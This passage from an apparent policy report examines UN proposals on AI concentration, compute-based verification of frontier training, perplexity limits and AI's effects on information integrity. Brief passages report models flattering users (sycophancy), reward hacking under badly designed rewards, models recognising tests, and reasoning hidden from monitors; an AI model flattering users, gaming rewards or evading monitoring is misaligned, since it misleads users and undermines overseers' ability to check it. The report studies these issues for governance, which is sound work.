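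The Panel also warns that concentrated AI could enable "authoritarian capture". This is plausible, because a government could more easily take over a few companies than many. Spreading compute more widely would not remove the danger, because some of the new owners would be governments that wanted it for surveillance.

### Cultural uniformity

The concern is that people all over the world will write and think more alike because they use the same few models. Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues tested the effect on writing in a 2025 experiment. They had 118 people from India and the United States write short texts on cultural topics, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'.

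This effect is real, but a short experiment cannot show that it lasts or that it changes a culture. The Panel says evidence on AI's cultural impact is still emerging. It is also unclear whether concentration causes the effect, because models from ten competing companies would probably produce similar suggestions if they were all trained on the same mostly English web.

Local models can do better on local tasks. The Panel reports that an AI assistant in one country's national health app was 93% accurate at first-line patient triage, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. Governments therefore have a practical reason to support local models, even if they are not concerned about culture.

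### Sharing processors

Participants in Bridgetown asked for shared regional pools of computing power. Guterres had already proposed shared regional centres and computing credits, according to the United Nations. Several countries would pay for one cluster and divide the time on it among their universities, ministries and start-ups. This makes sense for small states, which might each leave their own cluster idle for most of the week.

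India shows that public provision can work on a national scale. Its government offers researchers and start-ups about 38,000 processors at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour each.

A regional pool would be far too small to challenge the leading companies. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including associated hardware. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 29,000 chips, or 0.17% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, and the buyers would still have to pay for a building and electricity. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, the pool's share would fall by about 90% within two years unless its owners kept buying chips.

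The pool could adapt existing models to local languages, run them without sending patients' records abroad, and train engineers. Its members would still depend on Nvidia, TSMC and American export policy for new chips. They would also depend on the host country, so they should agree in advance that it must not cut off its neighbours' access during a dispute.

### The Global Fund

Guterres proposed a way to fund such projects in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorts countries into five tiers, from those with almost no AI capacity to those that develop leading models. A Global Fund for AI would start with $1–3 billion and focus on the lowest two tiers. It would help countries acquire a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, along with a national AI strategy. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries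 had no such strategy.

UN News (2026) reports that Guterres has since aimed for the top of that range, telling a summit in New Delhi that the amount was less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. It is also less than half the cost of Colossus. According to the financing plan, recent funding announcements might not reach 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa. If the whole fund were split equally among them, each would get about $62 million, which could pay for a useful national centre but only a small data centre.

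Contributions would be voluntary. Technology platforms, for example, could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions, which would raise $100–500 million for every $1 trillion. The plan compares this with an airline ticket charge that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006. The comparison is too favorable, because passengers in countries such as France must pay that charge, whereas a technology company could stop donating after a bad year.

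### A global data framework

In 2024, the UN's advisory body recommended a global framework for AI training data. The framework would provide common definitions, standards for recording where data comes from, and model agreements for exchanging data. Data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people who supplied it, could give those people some bargaining power.

A modest effort to collect data can be enough to build speech technology for a small language. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days by asking the public to read sentences aloud. It used the recordings to build a speech recognition system, and it limits outsiders' use of the data through a licence that puts Māori interests first.

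If a community publishes its recordings without such a licence, the largest AI companies can use them too, and they have the most compute to do so. Open data may therefore improve services in a language while strengthening the same few suppliers. But a strict licence could also keep out small local developers, and communities would struggle to prove a breach when companies do not disclose their training data. A framework could help by requiring developers to keep records that an auditor could check. It would not make companies share their user records unless governments passed much stronger laws.

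### Open-weight models

An open-weight model protects most directly against a supplier withdrawing access, because the user already has a copy. The Panel describes the trade-offs roughly as follows.

| Type of release | What is open | Control by third parties | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
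| Open-weight | The final weights, so users can adapt the model but not reproduce it | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The weights and some of the parts needed to reproduce the model, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development (rare) | The entire development process | Maximum | Almost none |

The table slightly oversimplifies. Some developers of proprietary models let customers adapt them, so "none" understates what third parties can do. "Medium" control may be of little use to a ministry that has the weights but lacks the processors and engineers to run them.

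The main objection, shown in the last column, is that the developer can do almost nothing once somebody has trained away an open-weight model's safeguards. The risk grows with the model's abilities. Adapting an open-weight model to predict crop yields is clearly worthwhile, but releasing one that could break into a national electricity grid would be a poor way to reduce the concentration of power.

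Users of open-weight models still depend on the developer to publish the next version, and it may choose not to. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so a country that adopts one may be running a Chinese model on American-designed chips. That is probably better than relying on one country for both, and the Chinese company cannot switch off the country's copy. Full openness is much less common than open weights. Only four of the 95 notable models of 2025 came with open-source training code.

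### Competition law

Competition authorities can block mergers and punish dominant companies that exclude their rivals. They generally cannot punish a company just for being dominant, and Jackson and Hogg point out that high profits may be a fair reward for innovation. Large companies that enter each other's markets can also increase competition, as Google did when it designed an alternative to Nvidia's chips.

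Authorities have taken little action on AI infrastructure so far. Companies can sometimes avoid a merger review by hiring a start-up's staff instead of buying the start-up, or by forming a partnership that falls below the legal threshold. According to a paper for the same OECD meeting, the European Commission opened two investigations into cloud services under the Digital Markets Act in November 2025. Such cases can take years. The US government sued Google over search in 2020 and did not obtain a remedy until 2025.

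Small countries can do even less. Barbados cannot break up Nvidia, and if it imposed a large fine, the company could stop selling there. The UN has had non-binding principles on competition since 1980, and it could help small countries' competition authorities share evidence or file joint complaints. But authorities in the United States, China and the EU would still make the most important decisions.

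### Access without control

In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, published by Tech Policy Press in July, McNeil (2026) argues that UN plans confuse getting more people to use AI with changing who controls it. A country that built data centres through domestic firms still reliant on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models would have more AI but not much more control over it. A Global Fund that accepted computing time, models and training from the dominant companies could deepen the dependence it was supposed to reduce.

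The UN's own financing plan partly supports this. It suggests that companies could supply services at cost or below market price "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A company that gives a ministry cheap cloud credits may well be gaining a future customer.

The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so McNeil's complaint that it fails to recommend redistributing control is a complaint about its mandate. The Panel also acknowledges that countries using foreign AI may lose practical control over it, and McNeil accepts that the UN cannot force a redistribution. The financing plan does include some safeguards: public disclosure of contributions, representatives of recipient countries on the steering committee, and independent experts to assess investments.

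McNeil also goes too far in saying that rapid adoption "necessarily" means more private infrastructure, since a ministry can run an open-weight model on a public cluster. A country with no AI engineers already has little control over AI, and its officials need some experience with these systems before they can negotiate a good contract or switch suppliers.

But McNeil is right that access does not automatically turn into control, and the Fund's design would affect whether it does. Donors could give mostly cash instead of credits so that recipients could choose their suppliers. They could also require any system they paid for to work with at least two companies' models, one of them open-weight. A ministry funded on those terms could keep its systems running if it lost a supplier, although it would still have no say in how the next frontier model was built.

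## Using compute to set thresholds and check compliance

Most countries depend on a few suppliers for chips, and this concentration also makes rules on frontier AI easier to check. *Verification* means checking whether a party is keeping to an agreement rather than taking its word for it. Without verification, a government that promised not to train a certain kind of model could not tell whether its rivals were keeping the same promise.

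Proposals for checking compliance usually start with compute, for reasons set out in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, and large data centres are hard to hide. Governments can both track chips and withhold them. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so a checking system would need only those companies to cooperate. The alternative is to look inside the model, but the Board considers current methods too weak to prove anything to another country.

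### From a model's size to a number of chips

A common estimate of the arithmetic operations in a training run is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more.

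Take a model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission. California and New York set the threshold in their frontier AI laws at 10^26, so a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations would exceed the EU threshold but fall below theirs.

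The formula can give an inspector the wrong figure in two ways. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N should count only those. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer's software rewards the model for good results on practice tasks.

The same arithmetic gives the hardware needed. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, 10,000 chips would finish the example in about 70 days. They would cost roughly $350 million at the price xAI paid for Colossus. A developer with only 800 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in a year.

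### The chain of checks

No single check would reliably catch a secret training run, so most proposals combine several. Governments and companies already have parts of each.

| Check | What exists | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | American export licences and sellers' own records | A worldwide register that follows each chip from factory to owner |
| Data-centre registration | Energy reports to an EU database | A register of AI chips and their operators |
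| Reports of large training runs | Notice to the European Commission at 10^25 operations | Notice to an international body, confirmed by the company supplying the compute |
| Inspections | Powers of national and EU regulators | International inspectors with access to data centres |
| Hardware | Confidential computing and optional location software | Chips that prove or limit how their owners use them |

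Sales records become unreliable once buyers resell the chips. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 would be enough for the example run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global register with bank-style identity checks on buyers. They want to make it possible to halt large training runs, and one of them belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. They accept that some of their mechanisms are not ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

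The EU has begun registering data centres, but to monitor energy use rather than AI. Operators must report on the energy use of any site whose computers need at least 500 kilowatts. The chips in the example would draw about 7 megawatts on their own, well above that threshold. But a regulator could not tell from the report whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

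The United States required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations under an order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an international version in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training. The company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. This check works less well for a developer that owns its chips, because no outside supplier is involved. A developer could also avoid the check by renting chips in a country that had not joined the system.

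The EU's AI Office can demand documents from a developer and evaluate its model, but no international body has a right to enter computing sites comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency's right to enter many nuclear sites. An inspector who could count a site's chips could estimate the maximum number of runs it could complete. A site with 10,000 H100s can complete at most about five runs like the example in a year. If the site had been busy all year but the operator's logs showed only two, the inspector could ask what else the chips had been used for.

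Hardware could make it possible to answer some of these questions without a visit. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, lets an evaluator test a company's model without seeing the model or revealing the test to the company. The Board warns that this protection would probably not withstand every attack by a government. Tamper-detecting meters on existing machines could report how much power the chips use and how much data passes between them, but not what they are computing.

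Software can also check a chip's location by timing its replies. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies to a server at a known location within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of it. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind.

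*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most ambitious design. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The processors in a cluster could combine their records to certify that a training run had stayed below an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact count or anything about the model. Opening the case would erase the secret keys inside and perhaps destroy the chip.

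Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but other experts disagree. The Board found estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Existing chips would also remain in use. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year and every new chip had the device, older chips would make up about 9% of capacity after two years. But the chips in use at the end of 2025 would still be enough to build about 1,700 clusters the size of the example.

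### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the number of operations needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer could match the capability of the example run a year later with 2.4 × 10^25 ÷ 6 = 4 × 10^24 operations. That is below both legal thresholds, and 1,700 chips could do it in 70 days.

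To keep covering models of that capability, the EU would have to lower its threshold at the same rate, to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. About 22 H100s could reach the second figure in a year, so the rule would by then cover many university departments. The sixfold yearly rate may be too fast for runs that small, because many improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Even so, a compute threshold can probably only delay the spread of a dangerous capability.

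Recent figures from Anthropic cast doubt on whether a compute threshold would catch even the leading models of the day. These should be easier to catch, since their developers can use efficiency gains to build more capable models instead of cheaper ones. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that the company used under 10^26 operations for most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and was a lead author of the 2020 paper that popularised the 6ND estimate. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations.

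On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have exceeded 10^26. That is a fair reading, but a law that covered only one or two of a leading company's models would still have a large gap.

McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs on its own had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. It expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors', so its recommendation deserves some credence.

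Regulators can also keep the compute threshold up to date. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel lower it whenever a model needs less compute than earlier models to reach a given score on a broad set of tests. The European Commission can already change its threshold without new legislation.

A rule could also cover more than single training runs. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. A company's total stock of chips may therefore be a better indicator of what it can build than the size of its largest run, and registers of chips and data centres would record that stock.

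### Limits based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring the model instead of the compute that went into it. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman (30 November), calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. AI companies would agree on the limits, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman chose perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

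*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. At each step the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. For n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three successive tokens. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. Its average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning.

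This measure is useful because it sums up a broad range of abilities in one number, it does not top out as ordinary tests do, and developers can check it before the later and possibly riskier stage of training begins. But Altman and Brockman left out most of what a regulator would need. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

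Kaplan welcomed the data that OpenAI had published and uses loss in his own research, but he objected to basing a limit on loss for three reasons, mainly that pretraining loss does not reflect anything a model learns through reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports these figures for OpenAI's older models, with capability measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
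|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

He also argued that the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer could make its model's loss look worse by changing how it finishes pretraining and still have an equally good product. Customers don't choose models by their perplexity, so the company would lose almost nothing by doing this.

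Finally, Kaplan feared that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. A badly designed reward can teach a model to seek a high score by improper means. Anthropic audited four models that it had trained together after pretraining, and misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. This is weak evidence, as Kaplan acknowledged, because the largest model was also the best at recognising tests. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that a model with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor.

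The objection about reinforcement learning is the most serious, but it does not make a perplexity limit useless. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity had improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, which would give governments and evaluators a lot more time.

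An international body would also have trouble comparing the losses that companies report. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two models have similar capability scores. The companies are evidently measuring different things. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that OpenAI used text from its own codebase. An agreement would need a common text that no developer had seen, and an evaluator might use confidential computing to run it through each model. The evaluator would need access to the model before its training is complete, which is much more intrusive than counting chips.

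Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after reinforcement learning, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies have committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to their own staff's. It would make sense for a UN framework to use compute as an easy first filter and base further requirements for developers on tests like these.

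### More owners, more sites to check

Verification is easier when compute has few owners, but the shared regional pools that participants in Bridgetown wanted would add owners. Even a $1 billion pool of about 29,000 chips could complete the example run in 24 days and reach 10^26 operations in about 100 days. If the Global Fund instead gave each of 48 vulnerable countries $62 million and they spent it all on chips, each could cross the EU's threshold in less than six months.

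Few of these countries have the engineers or data to train a frontier model, so the immediate danger is small. But someone could steal the chips or rent them under a false name, and inspectors would have 48 more sites to visit.

A regional pool is a better compromise than 48 national clusters, because many countries would share one site with one set of logs. The Fund could also require its recipients to register their chips and check the identity of anyone who books a large share of them. These conditions are much cheaper to meet when a data centre opens than afterwards.

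Another option is to supply hardware that can run models but cannot train large ones. Petrie and colleagues list a maximum cluster size as a minimal rule for small-scale uses. A health ministry could run an open-weight model on a few dozen chips that could not be linked to thousands of others. This would make verification much easier, but it would also build into the chips the present division between countries that make AI and countries that use it. Poorer countries would have good reason to refuse unless the large American and Chinese clusters came under equally strict checks.

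None of these measures would stop someone from using further training to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, because doing so takes few chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that their system could govern only frontier AI.

### Preventing abuse of the monitoring system

A government could use a global monitoring system for spying or coercion. A list of data centres and their capacity would help an enemy choose targets in a war, and records of who rents chips would reveal companies' plans. Some governments already distrust foreign hardware. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed tracking features for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would allow remote control.

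Hardware that can stop a computation is the most dangerous part. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. The updates would fix security flaws and could change the rules. But whoever issued them could shut down a country's chips within three months by withholding the next update, which would also stop the hospital software running on those chips. This would go further than the American export controls of June, which left customers' own computers working.

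Petrie and colleagues propose several protections. The design would be open source, so every government could look for backdoors. The chips could report only whether a run had complied. A quorum of states could control the rules. If five of nine governments had to approve each change, no single government could impose one, though five could still combine against the other four. Requiring unanimity would prevent that but would also let any member block an urgent security fix.

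They also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules. If these included running existing models on small clusters, a hospital could keep using its software even when its government was in a dispute with the states that controlled the updates. This protection seems essential for any country without a vote in the quorum.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rival states jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive tests. These centres would help the United States and China check each other, but they would protect smaller states only if those states had a say in running them.

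Governments could avoid much of the danger by starting with checks that cannot shut down computing, such as registers, notice of large computing runs and power meters. A country that found another cheating would have to respond through diplomacy or sanctions, which are slower than a remote lock but much harder to misuse in secret.

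## The information environment

Test results, incident reports and chip registers are useful only if people can tell genuine ones from fakes. The Panel's July report, published by the United Nations, warns that AI can erode the "shared reality" that a society needs for public trust and democratic debate.

The Panel does not define the phrase, which seems to mean that people who disagree about policy still accept many of the same facts and ways of checking them. At the report's launch, Maria Ressa said that "without facts, you can't have truth", that without truth there is no trust, and that without all three there is no shared reality (automatic transcript, United Nations).

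The report names three results of the erosion. People gradually lose the ability to tell truth from falsehood. Wrongdoers can dismiss real evidence as fake, which researchers call the *liar's dividend*. AI-generated posts can simulate public agreement (*synthetic consensus*). At least six things could cause these results: cheap fakes, targeted persuasion, chatbots that flatter their users, fluently worded errors, doubt about genuine evidence, and reliance on a few systems for answers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these causes than for others.

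### Cheap fakes

More than 70 countries held or planned national elections in 2024, so fakes could do damage in many places. The Panel cites a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, or about two per country. The researchers must have missed some, but the number they found is small.

A single fake could still matter in a close race. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording seemed to capture Michal Šimečka, leader of a liberal party, discussing how to rig the vote. His party came second, and nobody has been able to show whether the recording caused its loss. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got calls in a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the primary, which he won easily.

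The Panel writes at one point that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections, but it is more cautious in its case studies. In the most dramatic of these, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024. Much of that dispute concerned whether a platform had promoted one candidate over his rivals, rather than deepfakes.

The best recent evidence on organised campaigns is OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. OpenAI had banned the accounts of a Russian group and an Iranian one. It rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. OpenAI gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian campaign a 4, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026).

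The Russian group ran a sham research centre in Latin America under an invented director. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the group hired local researchers, who apparently did not know whom they were working for and wrote much of what the centre published. The group also made forgeries. During protests in Bolivia in May, it released a fake recording in which a water company employee seemed to say that the government was about to cut off the supply to La Paz, and the government had to issue a denial. In Peru, the operatives claimed to have posed as an education authority and persuaded schools to hold events about the Ukrainian nationalist Stepan Bandera. News of one event reached Poland, where a member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

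The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. It also posted batches of AI-written comments on social media, which hardly anybody liked or answered. This is one of the few documented attempts at something like synthetic consensus, and it seems to have failed.

Much of this work did not need AI. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), fakes made with AI were a minority of the Russian group's output. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. AI probably mattered more to the Iranians. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that it helped them write articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much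 harder a few years ago.

OpenAI's ratings measure how far a story spread, not how many people it persuaded, and the company sees only what happens on its own products. OpenAI reports that an earlier Russian campaign, with a bogus index of national "sovereignty", appears to have reached relatively small audiences. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly argues that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion.

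The harm to individuals is clearer. The Panel says 99% of deepfake videos target women and girls, including women journalists. This abuse can damage public debate by driving people out of it, even if nobody believes the videos.

### Persuasive chatbots

Chatbots are good at changing people's minds once a conversation is under way. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Models simply told to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points more than in a control group. Telling the models to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, the 27% increase that the Panel quotes. Extra training raised persuasiveness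 by up to 51% and let a small open-weight model match a version of GPT-4o. Around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Giving the models information about the participant added only 0.4 points on average, although many people fear that AI will tailor its arguments to each person's weaknesses. The models persuaded people mainly by making many claims, and the more persuasive settings tended to produce less accurate ones. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The inaccuracy did not seem to be what persuaded people, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

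*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a later study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. AI replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give money to Save the Children, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

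But these people were taking part in a study, and most users never ask a chatbot to argue with them about tax policy. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters a month to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot quietly argued against one group's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted the conversation. This moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. Another group had a single open argument at the end, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

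Part of the difference arose because the subject never came up for 40% of the group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. If the hidden instruction had no effect on those people, its effect on the others was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of the open argument, so a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a proper discussion.

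This is the most reassuring evidence available, especially because the researchers chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade. But it isn't conclusive, because the 95% confidence interval for the one-point effect runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, and a shift of 3.7 points would decide many elections.

### Flattery, errors and doubt

Developers train their models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. As a result, models tend to flatter users, which is called *sycophancy*. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users too much. The Panel links sycophancy to serious harm to vulnerable users, including deaths that are now the subject of lawsuits.

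Flattery has a subtler effect on ordinary users. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives. People who used a flattering model were more certain that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the model more, so a developer that makes its model less flattering may lose customers. The experiments dealt with personal disputes, and the evidence that flattery hardens political views is weaker.

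Errors are a more widespread problem, because a model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists in 18 countries to assess about 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and a major inaccuracy in 20%. Developers have released much better models since then, so the rates are probably lower now.

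The liar's dividend is harder to measure. The Bolivian government was telling the truth when it denied the water recording, but a government caught by a genuine recording could issue the same denial. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. The researchers collected their data before convincing AI video was common, so false denials of video may work better now.

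### Reliance on a few systems

Over a billion people use conversational AI each week, and a few companies supply most of the answers. A slant in one popular model could therefore reach more people than a slant in any newspaper.

A company can slant a model's answers deliberately or by accident. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed at once because the change was so clumsy. A government can also influence a model it does not own by controlling the news that developers use as training data. The Panel cites a 37-country study in which models rated countries with tighter media control more favourably.

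Chatbots may also weaken the news organisations that they depend on. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it did not. People may ask different questions in the two cases, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. Losing visitors reduces a publisher's advertising income, and American newspapers were closing long before chatbots arrived.

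### The proposed rules

Guterres published the UN Global Principles for Information Integrity in June 2024. The five principles are societal trust and resilience, healthy incentives, public empowerment, independent and pluralistic media, and transparency and research. The document recommends that technology companies label AI-generated content and give researchers data, that advertisers find out what their money pays for, and that governments protect journalists. Neither the principles nor the recommendations are binding. The advertising recommendation is probably the most promising, because a company can stop funding a site full of invented stories without an official having to rule on what is true.

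Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, want governments to negotiate a Declaration on AI and Information Integrity. They work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, and the declaration would be one of six annexes to a broader agreement. It would cover:

- watermarks and provenance records for synthetic media
- the duties of platforms and governments during elections
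- human responsibility for decisions about what people see and hear.

They also want people to be able to challenge such decisions and obtain a remedy. So far these proposals are headings without legal wording. Camelli and de Mooij call the expectations "enforceable", but a declaration normally isn't, so governments would have to pass their own laws. The election duties are the vaguest part. They could mean publishing who paid for an advertisement, or taking down any content the government dislikes.

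China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act includes similar duties. Such labels may not change what people think of the content. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policy. Most people who were told that AI had written the message believed it, but the label did not make the messages less persuasive.

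Access for researchers is less visible but may matter more, because most of the disagreements above are about evidence. EU law gives approved researchers a right to data from the largest platforms, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing research. Chatbots are harder to study because the conversations are private. Outside researchers also cannot secretly change a commercial chatbot's instructions for a random group of users, so Velez and colleagues had to build their own.

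### How provenance records work

A *provenance record* shows where a file came from and how people have changed it. The main standard comes from an industry group called C2PA. Suppose a reporter photographs a reservoir near La Paz:

1. The camera calculates a *hash* of the image, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the image.
2. The camera puts the hash into a record with details such as the time and the type of device, and signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the camera's manufacturer.
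3. An editor crops the photo. The editing software adds a second signed record, with a new hash and a reference to the first record. (If the picture had come from an AI image generator, the generator's record would show that.)
4. A reader's app recalculates the hash, checks the signatures, and looks for the certificates on a list of trusted ones. If anyone has changed the image since the last signature, the check fails.

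The provenance record is easy to lose. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, and many platforms delete attached data on upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with a provenance record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. A developer can also add a watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound itself, which is harder to lose. But anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can usually switch the watermark off.

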